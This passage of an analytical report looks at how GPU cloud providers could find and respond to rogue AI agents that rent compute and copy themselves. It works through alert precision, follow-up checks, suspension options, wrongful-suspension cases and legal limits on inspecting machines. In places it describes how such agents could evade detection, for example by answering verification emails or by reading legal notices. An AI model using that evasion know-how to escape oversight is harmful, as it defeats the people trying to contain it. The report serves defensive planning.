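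The 4 percent comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a banking industry group whose members reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 reports. Among institutions that kept track, law enforcement followed up a median of 4 percent of the reports, or very roughly one alert in 600. A paper from Swift, the network that carries messages between banks, gives a range of 2 to 10 percent for alerts that become reports, and says that such data are hard to collect. It also puts the "false positive rate" at about 70 to 95 percent, which must mean the share of alerts that are false, because a system that flagged 70 percent of innocent transactions would be useless.

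So banks already work with precision as low as the 0.3 percent in the worked example. At $50 an hour, spending 1,023 hours of analyst time to find nine agents costs about $5,700 per agent, which is within the range of about $300 to $18,000 per report that banks in the GAO review paid. But US law requires banks to look for and report suspicious activity, while a GPU cloud would be choosing to spend this much to find a paying customer.

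Suspicious activity reports are useful despite their low precision. In nearly 80 percent of the US tax agency's criminal investigations, the main subject was associated with such reports, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bank Secrecy Act filings used in most IRS-CI financial crime investigations* (2026). But the reports started only 11.7 percent of the agency's investigations, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a think tank critical of the reporting system. Investigators seem to use them mostly to learn more about people they already suspect. A GPU cloud's weak alerts might be useful in the same way if the provider kept them on file, even if few justified an investigation when they arrived.

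### Whether cheap follow-up checks solve the problem

The strongest argument against worrying about these numbers is that nobody has to investigate every alert by hand. A doctor who gets a positive result from a cheap screening test orders a better test before operating. Stripe's system decides in less than 100 milliseconds and automatically sends some risky payments to additional checks. If a provider could automate most of the follow-up, 3,060 false alarms would take little staff time.

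Running further automatic checks on the alerts works well if the checks are independent. Suppose each check flags 90 percent of the rogue agents that reach it and clears 95 percent of the legitimate accounts. Two such checks would reduce 3,069 alerts to 15, about half of them correct. An analyst could review those 15 in five hours.

But the accounts that reach the second stage were flagged because they resemble an unattended agent, and the next check may well flag them for the same reason. The lower half of the table assumes that each check clears only half of them.

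| Stage | Legitimate accounts left | Rogue accounts left | Precision | Analyst hours if the checks stop here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the first test | 3,060 | 9 | 0.3% | 1,023 |
| One independent check | 153 | 8.1 | 5% | 54 |
| Two independent checks | 8 | 7.3 | 49% | 5 |
| One overlapping check | 1,530 | 8.1 | 0.5% | 513 |
| Two overlapping checks | 765 | 7.3 | 0.9% | 257 |

Overlapping checks still cut the work by three-quarters, but more than 99 percent of the remaining alerts are false. Each check also misses some rogue agents, and after two checks the provider has missed nearly three of the ten.

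Some legitimate customers would stay flagged however many behavioural checks the provider ran. If 1 percent of the matching accounts run authorised agents without supervision, about 1,000 accounts may have GPU readings and traffic that look like a rogue agent's. Even if the checks found all ten rogue agents and cleared everyone except these 1,000 accounts, the precision would be only about 1 percent.

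The provider could try to separate these accounts by automatically messaging each account holder to confirm the rental. If 95 percent of the 1,000 customers replied and half of the ten agents did not, 50 legitimate accounts and five rogue ones would remain, giving a precision of 9 percent and about 18 hours of work. The result depends heavily on how many agents reply. An agent that can read its own email can also answer it, and if all ten did so, the only accounts left would belong to customers who had missed the message.

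*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond to a detector's signals, because acting on every signal is too expensive when hackers are rare and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. On a GPU cloud, waiting takes almost no staff time and lets the provider collect several more days of readings. It works much better against an agent that rents the same machine for months than against one that copies itself to another provider within hours.

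Automatic checks use computer time, and they can also lose the provider revenue if customers notice them. Stripe observes that a customer whose payment is declined at checkout often doesn't try again. If a provider questioned all 3,060 falsely flagged customers and 1 percent of them left, it would lose about 31 accounts. At $500 a month each, that is more than $180,000 a year in revenue, over three times the cost of having analysts do the whole sweep at $50 an hour. Silent checks on data the provider already holds avoid this loss, so it makes sense to run them first and message only the accounts that are still flagged.

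## Investigating an alert and choosing a response

In a sweep, the provider treats every account as equally likely to be the rogue agent. A lead is outside information that makes a few accounts much more likely than the rest, and a test that is nearly useless without one can be helpful with it.

### Starting from a lead

A good abuse report can narrow the search to one account, and a payment address can be almost as precise. If investigators find a cryptocurrency wallet on one copy of an agent, the provider can look up every account the wallet has paid for. The provider should first check whether the address belongs to an exchange, because exchanges send many customers' withdrawals from the same address.

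If the lead is a stolen model, the provider can look for workloads that match the developer's measurements of that model. A time window is a weaker lead and usually has to be combined with a second fact.

Suppose another cloud finds a copy of an agent running on two H100s and learns from its logs that it started a second copy at this provider between noon and 3 p.m. one day, also on two H100s. If the 17,000 matching accounts estimated for RunPod each started one rental a day, spread evenly, about 2,100 of them would have started one in that window. If one in ten of those used two H100s, about 200 accounts would remain, including the rogue agent's.

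The provider now runs the test from the earlier sweep, which flags 90 percent of rogue accounts and 3.06 percent of legitimate ones.

| | Sweep of all matching accounts | Search from the lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts tested | 100,000 | 200 |
| Rogue accounts among them | 10 | 1 |
| Rogue accounts flagged, on average | 9 | 0.9 |
| Legitimate accounts flagged | 3,060 | 6 |
| Chance that a flagged account is rogue | 0.3% | 13% |
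| Analyst time at 20 minutes an alert | 1,023 hours | A little over 2 hours |

By Bayes' rule, the same test has higher precision here because each account starts with a 1 in 200 chance of being the rogue one, compared with 1 in 10,000 in the sweep. A second, independent check that finds 90 percent of rogue accounts and clears 95 percent of the others would raise the precision from 13 percent to about 73 percent.

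The test still misses the agent one time in ten. If the case is serious, the provider's analysts can review all 200 accounts by hand in about 67 hours, though reviewing 100,000 this way would be infeasible.

Both the lead and the test can be less reliable than this example assumes. If there is only a 50 percent chance that the agent is among the 200 accounts, a flagged account has about a 7 percent chance of being rogue. The false-positive rate could also be higher in this group than among all customers, because these accounts were chosen for resembling the agent. At a rate of 20 percent, the test would flag about 40 legitimate accounts, and a flagged account would have only about a 2 percent chance of being rogue, even if the agent were certain to be among the 200.

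### The range of responses

Probably no more than one of the seven flagged accounts belongs to an agent, so the provider has to choose a response that would be acceptable even if it fell on six ordinary customers. The table lists the main options from mildest to most severe. Its entries are judgements, based partly on the contracts and cases below.

| Response | Cost to a legitimate customer | What it can reveal | Can the provider undo it? |
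| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More monitoring | Some loss of privacy | Whether the account keeps behaving like an unattended agent | Yes, by stopping and deleting the records |
| A question to the customer | A few minutes and some irritation | Whether anyone can explain the rental | No, an agent that reads the message has had a warning |
| Renewed identity check | Hours or days of paperwork | Whether a person or company still stands behind the account | Yes, unless a missed deadline triggers something worse |
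| Reduced quota | No room to grow, perhaps a missed deadline | Whether the account tries to rent more | Yes, at once |
| Suspension with data preserved | Its service stops, and its own customers may lose theirs | Whether anyone objects | Partly; access returns quickly, lost business may not |
| Termination | Loss of the service and possibly of all data | Little more than suspension does | Often not |

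More monitoring suits an account that has done no visible harm, such as recording GPU readings every second for several days or keeping flow records for longer than usual. The AWS customer agreement (2026) also lets the company bill more often than monthly if it reasonably suspects fraud. An earlier bill would show whether the payment method still works, but an agent with money would pay it.

Asking the customer about an alert can be useful, especially if an agent has taken over the customer's machine, because the customer can log in, look at the running programs and find one that nobody installed. When Google Cloud warns or suspends a customer over suspected abuse, its appeal process asks what caused the problem, whether it was intentional, whether somebody compromised the project and what the customer has done about it. A provider that suspects a rogue agent could ask the same questions.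 The most important is whether somebody compromised the project, which a customer can answer by saying that the program isn't theirs.

Reducing an account's quota gives the provider time to investigate, because it stops an agent from renting more GPUs under that account without taking a start-up's existing service offline. Google Cloud already gives companies that resell its services a similar control. If a reseller suspends a customer's sub-account, the customer can't create new virtual machines but can still use and modify existing ones. A lower quota wouldn't stop an agent from copying itself to another provider, so a team that expected this would also have to restrict the machine's outgoing traffic, which would do more harm if the customer is innocent.

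A suspension normally shuts the machine down. Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines* say that workloads stop, owners lose access, and the company marks a suspended project for deletion only after nine months. That leaves plenty of time to reverse a mistaken suspension, although a suspended billing account can permanently lose some resources if it stays invalid for long. Shutting a machine down also erases its memory, including the text an agent was working on. Files on disk survive if the provider preserves them.

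Termination can destroy evidence as well as a customer's work. In its agreement, AWS promises not to remove a customer's data for at least 30 days after an account closes, unless AWS terminates for cause. A provider investigating a possible rogue agent would usually gain little by terminating an account it has already suspended.

Whether suspension is justified depends partly on how many legitimate customers it would cut off for each agent. With the lead, suspending every flagged account would cut off between six and seven, so suspending an agent would have to prevent about seven times as much harm as suspending a legitimate customer causes. In the sweep, it would cut off 340. The case for suspension would be stronger if the provider had evidence that the agent was stealing passwords, and weaker if the flagged customers included a hospital.

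### What a reply proves

Authorised agents now answer messages for their owners, so a reply that a language model has clearly written is not suspicious.

How much the provider learns from messaging a customer depends on how many rogue agents would reply. If, as before, 95 percent of legitimate customers and half of rogue agents reply, a reply would reduce the chance that a flagged account is rogue from 13 percent to about 7 percent, and silence would raise it to about 60 percent. If every rogue agent replied, a reply would leave the chance almost unchanged.

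The provider would do better to question a person through a channel that the account doesn't control. For a company, it could call the telephone number in a public business register or contact a second administrator. If it used contact details from the account itself, an agent that controls the account could answer.

Google already uses a similar procedure when somebody asks to recover a project that seems to have no owner. Its support staff write to every registered owner at their primary, secondary and alternate addresses. They wait at least three business days, or 72 hours, after each attempt, up to a week in total. If nobody answers, the requester must provide evidence of ownership, which can include control of the company's domain or approval from at least two of the domain's administrators.

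A fraud team could adopt the method, but a week is too long to wait if the agent can copy itself within hours. The team could reduce the quota first and then wait for the answer, which would disrupt most legitimate customers very little.

Even a real employee who gets a routine message about a familiar account may confirm the rental without checking what runs on it, and a forgotten agent would then stay online. The provider should therefore ask what the machine does and who uses its output. A hobbyist may have no business register entry or second administrator, so for many small accounts the provider would have to rely on an identity check instead.

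Existing rules for abandoned projects would miss many forgotten agents. Google marks ownerless projects for deletion but exempts those with logged API activity or a linked billing account. Those exemptions protect working services whose owners have left, and an agent that is still running and paying its bills could easily qualify for both.

### When providers suspend the wrong customer

Cloud providers already suspend accounts over suspected abuse, and some mistaken suspensions have been expensive. None of the following cases involved a search for rogue agents, but they show what happens when a provider suspends a legitimate customer.

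The largest case affected Railway, a company that hosts software for other developers. According to the company's own *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's production account on 19 May 2026 in an automated action that covered many customers. Railway regained access at 22:29 UTC, nine minutes after the suspension time it reports. But its disks, machines and network connections each had to recover separately, and the outage lasted about eight hours.

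Railway also ran services on its own hardware and on AWS. Those machines stayed up, but the system that directed traffic to them depended on Google Cloud, so at the worst point no customer's services were reachable. Customers also could not retrieve their database backups, according to InfoQ (2026). Khanduri and De Arkland take responsibility for the design that let the effects of one suspension spread so far.

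Railway and Google disagree on whether there was a warning. Railway says Google did not contact individual customers beforehand. TechRadar's *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* (2026) reports that Google had found a surge of abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, across many accounts and had already warned the affected users.

A fraud team may also find that a suspicious account belongs to a platform with many customers of its own. Railway, for example, has more than three million users and hosts around 10 million services, according to TechRadar. If a rogue agent rented a machine through a platform like this, the cloud underneath might see only the platform's account. Suspending that account would stop the agent but also take down millions of legitimate services, so the cloud would do much better to pass the lead to the platform and let it find the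 individual customer.

SSLMate, a small company that manages website certificates, lost access to Google Cloud three times, as its owner describes in Ayer (2025), *Google Just Suspended My Company's Google Cloud Account for the Third Time*. Each time, its connections to customers' own Google Cloud accounts failed. In 2024, Google told the owner to write from the email address on the account, but his messages bounced because Google had disabled that address. Google also asked for project numbers that he could look up only by logging in.

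The third suspension began on a Friday in autumn 2025. Ayer appealed the same day, received an automated notice on Sunday that the suspension now covered everything, and regained access on Monday, soon after his post reached the front page of the forum Hacker News. He says Google never explained any of the three suspensions.

A renewed identity check led AWS to close a developer's account. The developer, whom Tom's Hardware's *AWS user's data returned* names as Abdelkader Boudih, describes the case in Seuros (2025), *AWS deleted my 10-year account and all data without warning*. In July 2025, AWS gave him five days to verify the account, whose bills of about $200 a month had been paid by a third party. The form expired before he completed it, and he did not receive another until 20 July. AWS then rejected his identity document and utility bill as unreadable and closed the account on 23 July.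 It also refused him read-only access to copy his data.

AWS restored the account two weeks later, after an employee read his post and took up the case. In *AWS Restored My Account* (2025), he reports that his servers had been stopped rather than deleted, although support staff had told him they were gone. His account was linked to the third party's, and AWS closed both when the third party stopped paying. Meanwhile, one of his clients, a call centre with 60 remote workers, had lost its server room to water damage. He couldn't restore its systems from his backups because the encryption keys were in the closed account.

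AI companies make similar mistakes. Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, a Latin American payments company, in April 2026. The notice mentioned "a high volume of signals" but did not identify them, according to Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions*. Anthropic restored access and apologised more than 15 hours after Belo's chief technology officer complained publicly.

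These cases can't show how often providers suspend the wrong customer, because they come from people who published their complaints. Publishing may also have helped them, since Ayer, Boudih and Belo all got their accounts back after a public post. A student with no audience might have waited longer. Most of the details come from the customers, and a provider may have had reasons it did not disclose.

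Human review before a suspension might prevent some of these errors. Tech Monitor reported that, after a dispute in 2018, Google said a second person would review any account flagged for fraud before the company suspended it. The action against Railway eight years later was automated, but it concerned abuse rather than payment fraud, so the promise may not have applied.

### Looking inside the machine

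Reading the files on a suspected machine could settle many cases. An agent's logs might show who gave it its task, when a person last wrote to it and whether it had copied itself. But a provider's contract may give it more freedom to shut the machine down than to read its files.

Under its customer agreement, AWS can suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk or could be fraudulent. AWS doesn't have to establish what is running, and customers are responsible for everything done under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it. AWS may also suspend a customer that has stopped operating in the ordinary course, which might cover an agent left running by a dissolved company.

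The same agreement says AWS will not access or use a customer's content except as necessary to maintain or provide its services, or to comply with the law or a binding government order. A provider might argue that investigating an attack on its own network falls within the first exception. That argument would be weaker for investigating an agent that paid its bills and caused no trouble.

Runpod's *Data Processing Agreement* allows the company to process personal data it holds for a customer only to provide the service, for other purposes the customer has agreed to, or as the law requires. But Runpod may use and disclose log files, metadata and telemetry to investigate fraud, spam and unlawful use. The agreement would therefore allow it to study an account's GPU readings without opening the account's files. It applies only to customers who sign it.

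Other contracts give the provider more freedom. In its agreement for custom machines, GPUhub says it will monitor the content a service exposes, suspend the account immediately if it finds anything illegal, and cooperate with the authorities. Content exposed to the internet is easier to check than an agent's private files, so even this clause may not cover the agent's own logs.

Privacy law adds limits that a contract alone can't remove. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that processes personal data on a customer's behalf must generally follow the customer's instructions. To use telemetry that identifies a person in its own investigation, the company needs its own legal basis, which fraud prevention can provide. The GDPR protects people whose emails a rogue agent has collected, even though the agent itself has no privacy rights under it. The provider also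 doesn't know in advance whether a flagged account's files belong to an agent, and in the worked example six of the seven flagged accounts belong to legitimate customers.

The easiest solution is often to ask the customer to inspect the machine, or to allow a joint inspection. If an agent has broken into a company's server, the company has good reason to agree. A refusal is only weak evidence of a rogue agent, since many legitimate customers store confidential data.

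A court order or another binding legal demand can override the contractual limit. Such a demand generally has to identify an account or a person and rest on a legal ground, such as a suspected crime, so it is much better suited to following up a lead than to sweeping through many customers' accounts. An agent that does honest work and pays for its GPU might give investigators no legal ground for a demand. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act also lets a provider disclose a customer's communications to the government without an order if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury.

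An order may also alert the agent. AWS promises to notify customers of such demands unless the law or the order forbids it. NVIDIA makes a similar promise for its cloud services, so that customers can object. These promises protect legitimate customers, but a rogue agent that controls the account's inbox would receive the notice. Investigators would need an order that forbids notification, and the provider would have to save the disk before anyone contacted the customer.

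Even with legal permission, the provider may not get a readable copy. The customer may have encrypted the files with a key the provider doesn't have, and confidential computing can prevent the provider from reading a running program's memory.

### What emergency planners ask of compute providers

The RAND research institute's report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments prepare for AI systems that people can no longer control by improving information sharing among everyone involved, including the tracking of computing resources. It also suggests that governments consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents. Most of its recommendations are for governments and AI developers, so a GPU cloud would have to decide for itself what records to keep and whom to tell.

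Heim and colleagues propose a more active role for providers, who would secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce rules by restricting access to computing power. One example is disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. Palisade's agents fit that description well, although the proposal as a whole concerns much larger workloads.

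A provider must find a system before it can disable it. Bollinger and colleagues point out that the companies best able to observe an agent's infrastructure, such as cloud providers, do not currently monitor for AI safety risks. They propose structured data sharing between infrastructure providers and independent monitors, which could supply leads like those in the worked example.

Speed matters because, as Somani and colleagues warn, containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They recommend that AI developers write and practise escalation procedures. A GPU cloud could do the same by deciding in advance who may freeze an account at night, how to preserve the account's disk and which outside contacts will be reachable.

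The provider would still have to decide when to call them. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. A fraud team whose best suspect has a 13 percent, or even a 73 percent, chance of being a rogue agent has no agreed standard for whether that is an emergency.
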